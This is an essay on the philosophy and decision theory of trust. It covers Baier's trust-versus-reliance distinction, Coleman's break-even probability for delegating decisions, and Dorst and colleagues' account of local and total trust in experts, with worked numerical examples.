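# Trusting an agent with a decision and trusting an agent as a whole

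## What is trust, and what is a decision?

Trust is an attitude we take toward people we depend on. We accept that they could let us down but expect that they will not. The person who trusts is the trustor, and the person trusted is the trustee. Parents trust a babysitter with their child, patients trust surgeons, and travellers trust passers-by who give them directions. Philosophers also write about trust in groups, governments and science, but most of them take trust between people as the model for these other kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*.

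Psychologists, sociologists and lawyers began writing about trust before most moral philosophers did. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier looked for a general account of the morality of trust and found scattered remarks in Plato and Aristotle, some discussion of trust in God and in governments, and a great deal about contracts. Many later accounts build on her paper or argue against it, usually starting from her distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them.

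### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform. People rely on a chair to hold them and on the weather not to turn twenty degrees colder without warning. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that relying on an event only requires planning on it happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will.

People rely on each other in this way too. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on any concern he had for them. If a friend promises to keep a secret and then repeats it at dinner, it makes sense to feel betrayed. Baier therefore tests for trust by asking what reaction would fit a failure. If only disappointment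 would fit, there was reliance without trust. Katherine Hawley, another philosopher of trust, makes the same point with a shelf that gives way under a vase. The owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed.

People often continue to rely on others they no longer trust. Baier imagines customers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop. If there is nowhere else to buy food, they keep shopping there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want his customers unharmed, so the same purchase can involve both reliance and trust. In her later lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and he knows that she has spies. She does not trust him, even if she predicts his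 behavior very well.

If that is right, a high probability of good conduct is not enough for trust. But on what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, trusting people just means seeing little risk in relying on them, whatever their motives. The usual objection is that these views leave no difference between trusting a person and relying on one. Anyone who wants to describe trust with probabilities has to answer this objection or accept it. One way to accept it is to allow two senses of "trust", as Paul Faulkner does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that his "predictive" trust is reliance plus a belief that the other person will do what is needed, and its failure warrants only disappointment. His "affective" trust, the only kind that can be betrayed, adds the expectation that the other person ought to do it and will do it for that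 reason.

Baier's test seems to pick out ordinary cases of trust well, but it seems to handle what philosophers call therapeutic trust badly. For example, parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house, believing that he may well abuse the privilege, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible in time. If he throws a party, they have little claim to feel betrayed, since they half expected it.

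Philosophers also disagree about whether trust is a kind of reliance. Most think it is reliance plus some extra ingredient, a view that Kelsall (2024) sets out to reject in *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* separates the two differently. It defines reliance as action and trust as a belief that can serve as grounds for the action, held toward someone whom the believer treats as a person and not as an object. It argues that the two can require different reasons, since a prize for leaving one's wallet with a stranger is a good reason to leave it with him but no reason to trust him. Whichever side is right about the definition, acting and trusting can each occur without the other. People rely on those they distrust when they have no choice, and they decline to rely on a trusted colleague when they know she is busy.

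### What makes a trustee trustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Either can exist without the other, since people trust swindlers and distrust honest strangers. A trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what the trustor is counting on.

Baier borrows a story by John Updike about a father who loves his son but fails him through incompetence. He coaxes the three-year-old to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, promises to catch him, and misses. The boy goes under and comes up choking. The father had misjudged what the two of them could manage. The boy goes on trusting him, which Baier finds less strange than it looks, because incompetence is easier to remedy than ill will.

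Philosophers agree much less about willingness. Baier explains it as goodwill, meaning that the trustee cares about the trustor or about the thing the trustor has handed over. Goodwill explains why a failure can hurt as it does, but critics have used counterexamples to argue that relying on it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us, and a confidence trickster relies heavily on his victim's goodwill without trusting her.

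Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment instead of goodwill. Suppose that a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is a bad judge of quantities, and the man at the next desk eats the leftovers. He relies on her for lunch, but he has no reason to feel betrayed if she brings less one day. Now suppose that they enjoy eating together, that she describes what she will cook tomorrow, and that he tells her how much he looks forward to it. If she then brings nothing, she may owe him an apology. Her feelings toward him could be the same in both cases, but in the second she has taken on a commitment. For Hawley, a person is trustworthy in some respect if she acts in line with her commitments, whatever her motive.

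Commitment explains trust in strangers better than goodwill does, but it also has a counterexample. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first. They followed it, and he felt betrayed even though they had done what they were committed to doing. Neither goodwill nor commitment fits every case, and some philosophers have concluded that "trust" covers several attitudes. For most purposes, a trustee needs competence and either goodwill or commitment.

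### Trusting someone, and trusting someone to do something

People ordinarily speak of trust in two ways. A woman may trust her neighbour to water her plants but not to look after her daughter. This is three-place trust, "A trusts B to do X", which involves a trustor, a trustee and a task. She may also say that she trusts her neighbour, with no task in mind. This is two-place trust, "A trusts B". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to H. J. N. Horsburgh in 1960.

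Writers differ on what goes in the third place. The political theorist Russell Hardin puts a task there, and thinks that people rarely trust someone without trusting them to do a particular task. Others use a domain, such as money or medicine. Baier prefers a valued thing that the trustor leaves in the trustee's care, though she admits that it is sometimes hard to say what the thing is.

One of Baier's hard cases is a woman who walks into lonely library stacks after judging that the few people there are harmless. Baier concludes that the woman trusts these strangers with her immediate peace and safety, but not with her long-term safety. This is more than trusting them to leave her alone, because she would be grateful if one of them shoved her out of the way of a toppling bookcase. But she would be furious if one of them seized her from behind, leaving her unhurt but terrified, and explained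 that this would teach her to be more careful, even if the explanation was sincere. Unless we specify what she trusted them with, it is hard to explain why the well-meant ambush breached her trust and the shove did not.

Philosophers dispute which of the two forms is more basic, but people use both every day, and a person can trust a neighbour in one sense but not the other.

### The two decisions in any act of trust

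The trustor decides whether to rely on the trustee. If she does, he then has choices of his own to make.

A reader for the journal that published Baier's paper doubted that a trusted person always has something to decide, and gave the example of a child sent to post a letter in the box on the corner. Baier replied that in Washington the authorities seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. A child who finds the box sealed has to decide what to do, and the parent trusts him to be sensible and bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or wander off in search of another box. Surgeons and plumbers have far more discretion, because the customer usually cannot say what they should do to put things right. Baier remembered postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who read her postcards and told her the news as they handed them over. This was hardly proper, but it was also how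 they knew that she had moved, and they delivered to her new address without instructions.

She makes this part of the definition in the lectures, where to trust someone is to let them decide how to advance one's welfare on a given matter, and to wait a while before asking them to account for what they did. She contrasts trust with mechanical dependability. A man who has given his bank a standing order for the same flowers every year will never miss his wife's birthday, but she could say only with some irony that she trusts him to remember it.

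A delegated decision is a choice that the trustor leaves to the trustee. Parents decide for themselves whether to hire a babysitter, but they may leave him to decide whether to call a doctor about a mild fever. Delegated decisions have limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded them, even if he means well. Delegation is also risky because a careless surgeon can present the result as an honest exercise of judgement, and the more discretion the surgeon has, the harder it is for the patient to tell.

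The trustor decides whether to rely on an agent, which is not quite the same as deciding to trust it. Baier points out that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. They either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. Much trust, such as that between an infant and a parent, has no starting date. But the parents can choose whether to go out for the evening, and decision theory can describe choices like that.

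### Decision problems and expected value

The standard description of a decision comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*. An agent faces a decision when it has two or more acts to choose among. The result of each act depends on the state of the world, which the agent usually does not know. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A decision problem consists of the acts, the possible states, and the result of each act in each state.

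The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and scores each outcome by how much she would like it.

| | It rains (chance 0.6) | It stays dry (chance 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

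The expected value of an option is the average of its scores, with each score weighted by the chance of the state that produces it:

- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

She should take the umbrella, even though leaving it offers the best outcome in the table.

The sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. If getting wet scores 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free 8, she ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 on average and taking it scores 4. The scores measure preference, which need not be proportional to money. In an example from Daniel Bernoulli (1738), a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing, so it returns 10,000 on average. Buying it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt the pauper far more.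 Theorists call the average of such preference scores, weighted by probability, expected utility.

The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends. It also sets out four challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

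Suppose the walker has a companion who wants exactly what she wants and has seen a forecast that is always right. If she leaves the umbrella to him, he will take it only when rain is coming, and her expected value rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. If he has seen no forecast and tosses a coin, it falls to 4.5, and she would do better to take the umbrella herself. The delegated decision is still whether to take the umbrella. Her own decision is whether to leave that choice to him, and one of her uncertainties is how he will choose.

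The expected-value calculation would be the same if she were consulting a barometer, which cannot betray anyone. She can use it to decide when relying on her companion is worthwhile, but it leaves out whether he cares about her or has committed himself to anything. By Baier's test or Hawley's, that distinguishes trusting him from using him as an instrument.

The theory also doesn't fix how large a decision has to be. Savage counts the choice of a whole policy as one decision. In his example, a man finishing an omelette has to decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten, and "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that spoils everything" can be a single option. Similarly, the walker could let her companion decide about today's umbrella, about umbrellas from now on, or about the route and lunch as well. If she says afterwards that she trusts him, she might mean with any of these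 decisions, and the forecast that made him a good judge of umbrellas doesn't help him choose lunch. This raises the question of whether trust is a judgement about an agent, or about an agent and a decision.

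## Why might the same agent deserve trust on one decision and not on another?

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman describes a farmer who had just bought his farm when his hay baler broke, with rain on the way. He needed the hay to feed his cattle through the winter. A neighbour fetched another farmer, a stranger to the newcomer, who owned a baler. He got all the hay in before the rain and asked only for the cost of his petrol. Coleman counts this as trust, because the second farmer gave up an afternoon on the assumption that the newcomer would one day help him in return. But he drove the baler himself, which reduced the risk of damage, so he had to trust the newcomer to return a favour but not to handle an expensive machine.

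It would have been reasonable to treat the two matters differently. The newcomer might have been honest but clumsy with machinery. He might also have cared more about his standing among his neighbours than about someone else's baler. And a wrecked baler would have been a greater loss than a wasted afternoon. A difference in competence, motive or stakes can make the same person a good choice for one decision and a bad one for another.

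### Competence and motive

Competence is the least controversial of these reasons. A good accountant may be a terrible driver, so skill with tax returns is no reason to trust someone's driving. The facts worth knowing about a person also depend on the decision. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, imagine an anxious father who asks his son about a boy who is accompanying his daughter. The father wants to know about the boy's character and upbringing, not his artistic talent or the colour of his car. If he were looking for someone to paint the scenery for a school play, he would ask about artistic talent first.

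Motives vary because the trustee has much more to gain from letting the trustor down on some decisions than on others. Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) gives the best-known account of this, in a passage reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. Hardin thinks one of the most common reasons for trusting people is that they want their relationship with us to continue, which gives them their own reason to consider our interests. He calls this encapsulated interest, because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

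Someone who is trustworthy for this reason is trustworthy only within limits. Suppose an assistant's job is worth $10,000 more to him than any other job he could get. He has a good reason not to pocket $100 from a purchase, since he could lose the job over it. But if a supplier offers him $30,000 to steer a contract its way, he would profit even if he lost the job. Wanting to keep the job also gives him no reason to be honest when his employer could never find out, and little reason in the week before he retires. His character and his feelings about his employer could be the same in all of these cases. Conscience or affection might still restrain him where self-interest does not, and Hardin offers encapsulated interest as only one reason to think someone trustworthy.

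Some scholars deny that this is trust at all. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell reports Becker's argument that trust of this sort is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power, but replies that Becker over-simplifies. The argument has some force, since Baier's suspicious wife controls the money and her husband has an interest in staying on good terms with her. But even if Becker is right that this shouldn't be called trust, what a trustee stands to gain still varies from one decision to the next and affects what he is likely to do.

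Castelfranchi and Falcone combine competence and motive in a single number. They multiply the trustor's confidence that the trustee will have the opportunity to do the task, her confidence that he can do it, and her confidence that he will, assuming that the three are independent. If she is certain about the opportunity, an assistant she rates at 0.7 for ability and 1 for willingness gets the same score, 0.7, as one she rates at 1 for ability and 0.7 for willingness. But she would respond to them differently, since training would help the first and supervision would help the second.

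### How reliable does the trustee have to be?

In Coleman's other main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, one Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it received £200,000, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager of the Norwegian department had arranged the payment through a bank in Amsterdam, with no contract or signature. He later described such decisions as an equation whose one unknown was whether it would work out.

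Coleman argues that the manager was in the same position as someone deciding whether to place a bet. Three quantities matter:

- p, the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy
- G, what the trustor gains if he does
- L, what she loses if he does not

She measures the gain and the loss against what would have happened if she had not trusted him. If she delegates, she has a chance p of gaining G and a chance 1 − p of losing L, so delegating pays on average when

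pG > (1 − p)L.

Coleman writes this as a comparison of ratios, p/(1 − p) > L/G. Adding pL to both sides of the first inequality gives p(G + L) > L, and so

p > L/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the interest and future business were worth £5,000 to Hambros, the manager needed to be more than 200,000/205,000, or about 98%, sure that the shipowner would repay. He may well have been that sure of a client he knew.

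The same calculation can give different answers for different decisions by the same trustee. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to let her assistant schedule her meetings, make routine purchases or negotiate contracts. The gain might be the value of the time she saves, plus any improvement on what she would have done herself. The figures below are invented.

| Delegated decision | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Break-even probability | Average result of delegating |
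|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.99 | $20 | $10 | 0.33 | +$19.70 |
| Purchases | 0.95 | $50 | $200 | 0.80 | +$37.50 |
| Contracts | 0.70 | $2,000 | $50,000 | 0.96 | −$13,600 |

She should leave the scheduling and the purchases to him and keep the contracts, because he is worse at contracts and they require more accuracy. Even if he handled contracts as well as he handles purchases, his 0.95 would fall just short of the 0.96 required, and she would lose $600 on average each time. His actual 0.70 would be good enough for a minor contract with the same $2,000 gain and a possible loss of only $4,000, where the break-even probability is 0.67.

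The stakes alone can also change whether she should delegate. Suppose the assistant is equally good at buying expensive equipment and office supplies, with a success rate of 0.95, and a good purchase still saves her $50, but a mistake would now cost $2,000. The break-even probability rises from 0.80 to about 0.98, and she would lose $52.50 on average by delegating. Delegating stops being worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than $950.

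The break-even probability depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain, so it would still be 0.80 if a purchase could gain the manager $500 or lose her $2,000. This assumes, as Coleman does, that the trustor neither avoids risk nor seeks it, but many people do avoid it. If the manager minded each dollar lost five times as much as she valued each dollar gained, she would treat the $200 loss on an ordinary purchase as if it were $1,000. Her break-even probability would be just over 0.95, and she would make the purchases herself, while a less cautious manager with the same opinion of the assistant would leave them to him.

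Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow for a trustor who limits the damage she will accept. She refuses to delegate when the possible loss exceeds that limit, however unlikely the loss is and however much she could gain. If losing $50,000 would bankrupt the manager's firm, she might refuse to delegate contracts even to someone who succeeded 99% of the time, even though delegating would gain her $1,480 on average.

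Castelfranchi and Falcone also reject a definition by the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who reserved "trust" for cases where the trustor has more to lose than to gain, which means the break-even probability is above one half. On Deutsch's definition, leaving purchases to the assistant could involve trust, but leaving the scheduling to him could not, because a mistake there costs $10 and success is worth $20. They reply that everyday decisions with small risks also need trust, only less of it. This seems to me to match how people use the word, though the calculation is the same under both definitions.

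In practice, the trustor often knows p less well than she knows the gain and the loss. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, objects to accounts that start from objective risks, because people must choose with the knowledge they have. Two managers with different experience of the same assistant can therefore reasonably reach different verdicts. According to Coleman, the trustor looks for information to move her estimate well away from the break-even point. The manager has little reason to investigate the assistant's scheduling, because delegating it would be worthwhile even if he succeeded only half the time. But if a bad purchase could cost $900, the break-even probability would be 0.947, and a few more observations of his work could change her mind.

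### Does trust itself change with the stakes?

One might object that the manager trusts her assistant just as much when a mistake would cost $2,000. She still believes he gets 95 purchases in 100 right and is only less willing to act on that belief.

Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, separates belief from action. He defines trust as the trustor's estimate of how likely the trustee is to behave as the trustor prefers, and trustworthiness as the actual probability of that behavior. He assigns the costs of different choices to theories of decision, which he thinks people should not confuse with theories of trust.

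In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, the psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour, and say that risk and stakes affect whether the attitude leads to the behaviour. In some of the research they review, people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, which might happen when they think the risks are high. Conversely, in one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

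The sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition of trust seems to support both sides. Bauer quotes the part that defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent assesses another. This is a belief, and it does not depend on the stakes. But Castelfranchi and Falcone quote Gambetta's explanation that when people say they trust someone, they mean he is likely enough to do something beneficial, or at least not harmful, for them to consider cooperating with him. How likely he has to be depends on what they could lose.

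If trust is the probability, the manager trusts her assistant with purchases to degree 0.95, whatever they cost. If trusting him means the probability is high enough to justify delegating, she trusts him with the office supplies but not with the expensive equipment. A fixed scale can also mislead about whether to delegate. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) describes a scale for theories like Gambetta's on which 1 is complete trust, 0 is complete distrust and 0.5 is uncertainty. An estimate of 0.40 for scheduling would be on the distrustful side of this scale but still above the break-even probability of 0.33.

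Trust can also be defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. According to Mayer and Davis, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it this way and treats the risks people then take as outcomes of trust. Whether this willingness varies with the stakes depends on how we describe it. It varies if we say that the manager is willing to risk $200 on the assistant's judgement but not $2,000. But she may have been willing all along to leave him any purchase where a mistake would cost less than $950, and that willingness stays the same when she takes over buying the expensive equipment.

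Even if trust is only a belief, most of the argument for judging it decision by decision still holds. The manager's estimates are 0.99 for scheduling, 0.95 for purchases and 0.70 for contracts, and these differ before anyone considers the stakes. The stakes can also change the estimates. In Bauer's example, Peter lends John 20 euros and trusts him to some degree to repay it. If the loan were $50,000, Bauer would expect both Peter's trust and John's trustworthiness to change. A large debt is harder to repay, and on Hardin's account it also gives John more to gain by ending the relationship. Higher stakes could also make someone more trustworthy, since people are often more careful with things that matter.

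A harder problem for the belief view is that the chance of success depends on more than the trustee. Castelfranchi and Falcone contrast "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed" with a case where the task is easy but the trustor doubts the person. The probability of success could be the same in both cases. If the assistant fails at 30% of contracts because the other side's lawyers are unusually difficult, the manager might trust him completely and still be right not to send him. A low p therefore makes delegating risky without implying that she distrusts him.

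The economist Oliver Williamson thought that calling a calculated risk "trust" added nothing to the description. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but they think it consists mainly of the beliefs behind the probability, such as beliefs about the trustee's ability and intentions. The trustor can also use those beliefs to work out how to improve her chances, which she couldn't do with only a probability such as 0.70.

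Some of this disagreement is probably about words. Simpson (2023) argues in *The Value of Trust* that trust takes several forms and that it is a mistake to look for a single attitude behind them all, because people take a root notion and apply it in new contexts. Both "I'd trust him with $200 but not with $2,000" and "I trust him as much as ever, but I can't afford the risk" are good English.

The manager can delegate well on either view, as long as she considers both the probability and the stakes. Which view she takes matters more when she gives a colleague her opinion of the assistant. If she says only that she trusts him with purchases, a colleague with more to lose could be misled. The colleague can judge whether he is reliable enough for her own purchases if the manager tells her that he gets 95% of them right.

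### The goal behind the task

Chen adds a further detail to three-place trust. On this analysis, trust is a relation between a trustor, a trustee, an action, and a goal that makes the action desirable. Chen's paper is about AI, but the same analysis applies between people. (Chen writes the goal as G, which has nothing to do with Coleman's G for gain.)

Suppose the manager asks her assistant to book a flight. If she wants to spend as little as possible, he may be excellent at this, because he always finds the cheapest fare. If she wants to arrive rested for a negotiation, he will often get it wrong, because the cheapest fare may be an overnight journey with two changes. The mistake could also cost her much more than a better ticket would have. She makes the same request in both cases, but p, G and L all differ.

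Chen assumes this four-place relation without arguing for it. Three places are enough when the trustor can foresee what will matter, because she can then describe the task fully, for example as "book a flight that gets me there rested". But she often delegates a decision because she can't foresee what will matter, and the trustee then needs to know the goal to choose well. Baier's child could bring the letter home when he found the mailbox sealed because he understood that his parent wanted it posted safely.

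Chen also notes that neither the three-place nor the four-place form covers two-place trust.

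## What is the difference between trusting someone with one decision, one subject and every decision?

If trust applies to particular decisions, then trusting someone as a whole might mean trusting them with every decision. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues formalize this idea in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They use "expert" for anyone or anything worth deferring to, such as a weather forecaster or a person's own evidence. On their account, deferring to an expert means preferring to give her a power of attorney, which lets her choose using her own probabilities but the trustor's payoffs. A forecaster deciding whether a walker should take an umbrella, for example, would combine her own estimate of the chance of rain with the walker's dislike of getting wet.

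If the trustor doesn't delegate, she chooses for herself using her current probabilities. She has to decide whether to delegate before she hears what the expert thinks.

For a decision problem D, let S be the policy of taking whichever option the expert's probabilities favour. The trustor may not know which option that will be, but she can still work out what the policy is worth on average. If E stands for expected value by her own probabilities, she trusts the expert with D when

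E(S) ≥ E(o) for every option o in D.

She has local trust in the expert on a question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, when this holds for every decision problem whose payoffs depend only on the answer. She has total trust when it holds for every decision problem.

Trusting someone with one decision can require little of them. Suppose the walker's companion judges the weather by the clouds. On half of all days the sky is dark and he is certain it will rain, but it rains on only 60% of those days. On the other days he is certain it will stay dry, but it rains on 20% of them. The walker hasn't looked at the sky and puts the chance of rain at 0.4. With the scores from the umbrella table, she expects 6 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 6.5 if she lets him choose. But on a dark day he would also risk $900 to win $100 by betting on rain, and by her estimate that bet loses $300 on average.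 She should let him decide about the umbrella but not about the bet, although both decisions depend on whether it rains.

The umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 0.5, so that decision tests only whether his probability is on the right side of 0.5. Local trust tests whether his probability is on the right side of every possible threshold.

Local trust is also limited to a particular question, as is most deference in ordinary life. For example, Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to political opponents about what the opponents' favourite news network reports, but not about whether the reports are correct.

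### Why not just copy the expert?

An older account of deference is simpler. On the principle known as Reflection, a trustor who learns that the expert gives rain a probability of 0.7 should give it 0.7 too. In its full form, if she learned all of the expert's probabilities, she would adopt all of them:

Pr(A | the expert's probabilities are ρ) = ρ(A), for every proposition A.

Someone who satisfies Reflection will always be at least as happy to let the expert decide as to decide themselves. But Reflection is too strict for experts who doubt their own expertise, whom Dorst and colleagues call modest.

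They illustrate this with two possible worlds, which we can represent with two doctors. A patient knows that either Ann or Ben understands his illness better, and he thinks each is equally likely. "The expert" means whichever of them does. If Ann is the expert, she is 90% confident that she is, and if Ben is the expert, he is 80% confident that he is.

Suppose the patient learns that the expert is 90% confident that Ann is the expert. The expert would hold that opinion only if she were Ann, so he can now be certain that she is. But Reflection tells him to be 90% confident, which would break the laws of probability. The same thing happens with any modest expert. She gives a probability below 1 to being the expert, but anyone who supposes that she is the expert has to give it a probability of 1.

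The patient is still better off letting the expert decide. If he bets $1 at even odds on which doctor it is, he expects to gain nothing. If he leaves the bet to the expert, he wins $1 either way, because Ann would bet on Ann and Ben would bet on Ben. The expert is also closer to the truth in both cases, at 0.9 or 0.8 compared with the patient's 0.5.

Some philosophers have repaired Reflection with a principle called New Reflection, which asks the trustor to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she also learned that she was the expert. Ann would then become certain of this, and the patient could agree with her. New Reflection is too lenient. If whichever doctor is the expert is 80% confident that the other one is, New Reflection still lets the patient defer, because learning the truth would correct the mistake. But if he gives this expert a power of attorney over the $1 bet, he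 is certain to lose the bet.

### Following the expert across a threshold

Total trust is weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection. Dorst and colleagues found a way to state it without mentioning decisions. Take any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a gamble, and any threshold t. Then

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t.

If the trustor learned only that the expert expected at least two inches of rain, she would expect at least two inches herself. She doesn't have to adopt the expert's exact figure. The authors call this condition "Total Trust" and the preference for delegating "Value", and prove that anyone who satisfies one satisfies the other.

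One half of the proof is easy to follow, though the other half takes much longer. Suppose the condition fails, so that on learning that the forecaster expected at least two inches, the trustor would expect only one and a half. Suppose also that the trustor can choose between a dollar for each inch of rain and a fixed payment just under $2. The forecaster will take the dollar per inch whenever her estimate is two inches or more, and on those days the trustor expects to get $1.50. The trustor would do better to take the fixed payment every day, so she should not delegate this decision.

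Local trust on whether it will rain has two conditions. If the trustor learned that the expert's probability of rain was at least t, her own probability would be at least t, and if she learned that it was at most t, hers would be at most t. Total trust only needs to state the first condition, because applying it to the negative of each quantity gives the second.

### Alice the forecaster

*Local Trust*, an essay based on the paper, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who announces one of four probabilities of rain. The trustor believes the following about her.

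| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing a forecast, the trustor puts the chance of rain at 40%. If she learned that Alice's forecast was at least 75%, she would raise this to 75%. If she learned that it was at least 25%, she would raise it to 50%, and if she learned that it was at most 25%, she would lower it to about 17%. Alice meets the threshold condition at every threshold. But the trustor does not satisfy Reflection, because if she learned that Alice's forecast was exactly 75%, she would put the chance of rain at 70%.

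Now consider a bet that pays 1 − t if it rains and loses t if it stays dry. Its break-even probability is t, and someone who gives rain a probability of c expects to make c − t. If the trustor decides alone, she accepts when t is below 0.4 and makes 0.4 − t on average. Otherwise she refuses and makes nothing. If she delegates, Alice accepts whenever her forecast is at least t, and the average result is

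(share of days when Alice accepts and it rains) − t × (share of days when Alice accepts).

At t = 0.2, Alice accepts on every day except those when she says 0%. These are four-fifths of all days and include all the rainy ones, so the result is 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. The last column below gives the result if the trustor could instead hear Alice's forecast and decide for herself.

| Break-even probability t | Deciding alone | Delegating to Alice | Hearing Alice, then deciding |
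|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.72 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding alone and is usually better. The tie at 0.75 assumes that Alice accepts bets she considers exactly fair. She only just passes at that point, and if it rained any less often after she said 75%, the trustor should decide some bets herself.

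Larger stakes don't change the comparison, because they only multiply the result. Having more than two options doesn't change it either. Choosing between no rain insurance, basic cover and full cover amounts to two bets, one on whether to buy basic cover and one on whether to pay extra for full cover. If the trustor is happy to leave each bet to Alice, she can leave Alice the whole choice.

Hearing the forecast first is better still when t lies between 0.70 and 0.75. Alice accepts those bets when she says 75%, but the trustor knows that the real chance is 70% and would refuse them. *Local Trust* compares the trustor to a patient whose doctor gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. The patient might prefer the doctor's judgement to his own first guess and still do better by combining it with what he knows of his medical history, whereas under Reflection he would have nothing to add.

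The expert can also be too cautious. In another example from *Local Trust*, the trustor starts out thinking rain is 50% likely, and Alice will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. The trustor is sure that it will rain if Alice says 60% and stay dry if she says 40%. The trustor would leave any bet on rain to Alice rather than decide without hearing her forecast. But if a bet needs a 70% chance of rain to break even, Alice would never take it, while a trustor who had heard her say 60% would take it and win.

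### From one subject to every decision

The trustor should let the original Alice make any bet on rain, but not every decision. Suppose someone offers a bet on rain that has a break-even probability of 0.72 and is void unless Alice says the chance of rain is 75%. Alice will accept the bet whenever she says 75%, and the trustor expects to lose 0.02 each time. The payoff depends on Alice's forecast as well as on the weather, so this isn't only a bet on rain. Although the trustor knows less than Alice about rain, she knows better than Alice how far to believe Alice's forecasts.

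Bets like this explain why total trust and Reflection coincide when the expert is certain of her own expertise. If the trustor's probability would still differ from the expert's after hearing the expert's opinion, there is a conditional bet that the trustor should decide on herself. Local trust on rain doesn't cover that bet, so it allows the gap between 75% and 70%.

Checking an expert on one yes-or-no question after another is not enough to establish total trust. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be enough for the trustor to follow the expert's probabilities for all propositions, including conditional ones, but a computer search by his co-authors found a counterexample with three possibilities, such as snow, dry weather and rain.

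| | Snow | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustor's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| The expert's, if it is going to snow | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The expert's, if it is going to be dry | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The expert's, if it is going to rain | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The trustor here would let the expert make any bet on snow, any bet on rain, and any bet on whether the day will be dry. But suppose a gamble wins $29 if it snows, loses $3 if it is dry and loses $13 if it rains. The expert expects to make $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, depending on which row she is in, so she will certainly accept. The trustor expects to lose $0.26 and should refuse. Someone can therefore deserve trust on every yes-or-no question about a subject but not on a decision that depends on several of those questions at once.

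Reflection differs from trust here. Gallow (2023), in *Local and global deference*, compares copying an expert's probability for each proposition separately with copying all her probabilities on learning them all. He proves that the two can differ only if the expert's possible opinions form a peculiar kind of loop. The smallest such loop has three worlds, and in each one the expert divides her confidence equally between that world and the next. Gallow concludes that philosophers can ignore the difference, but they can't ignore it for trust, because it arises in the weather gamble without any such loop.

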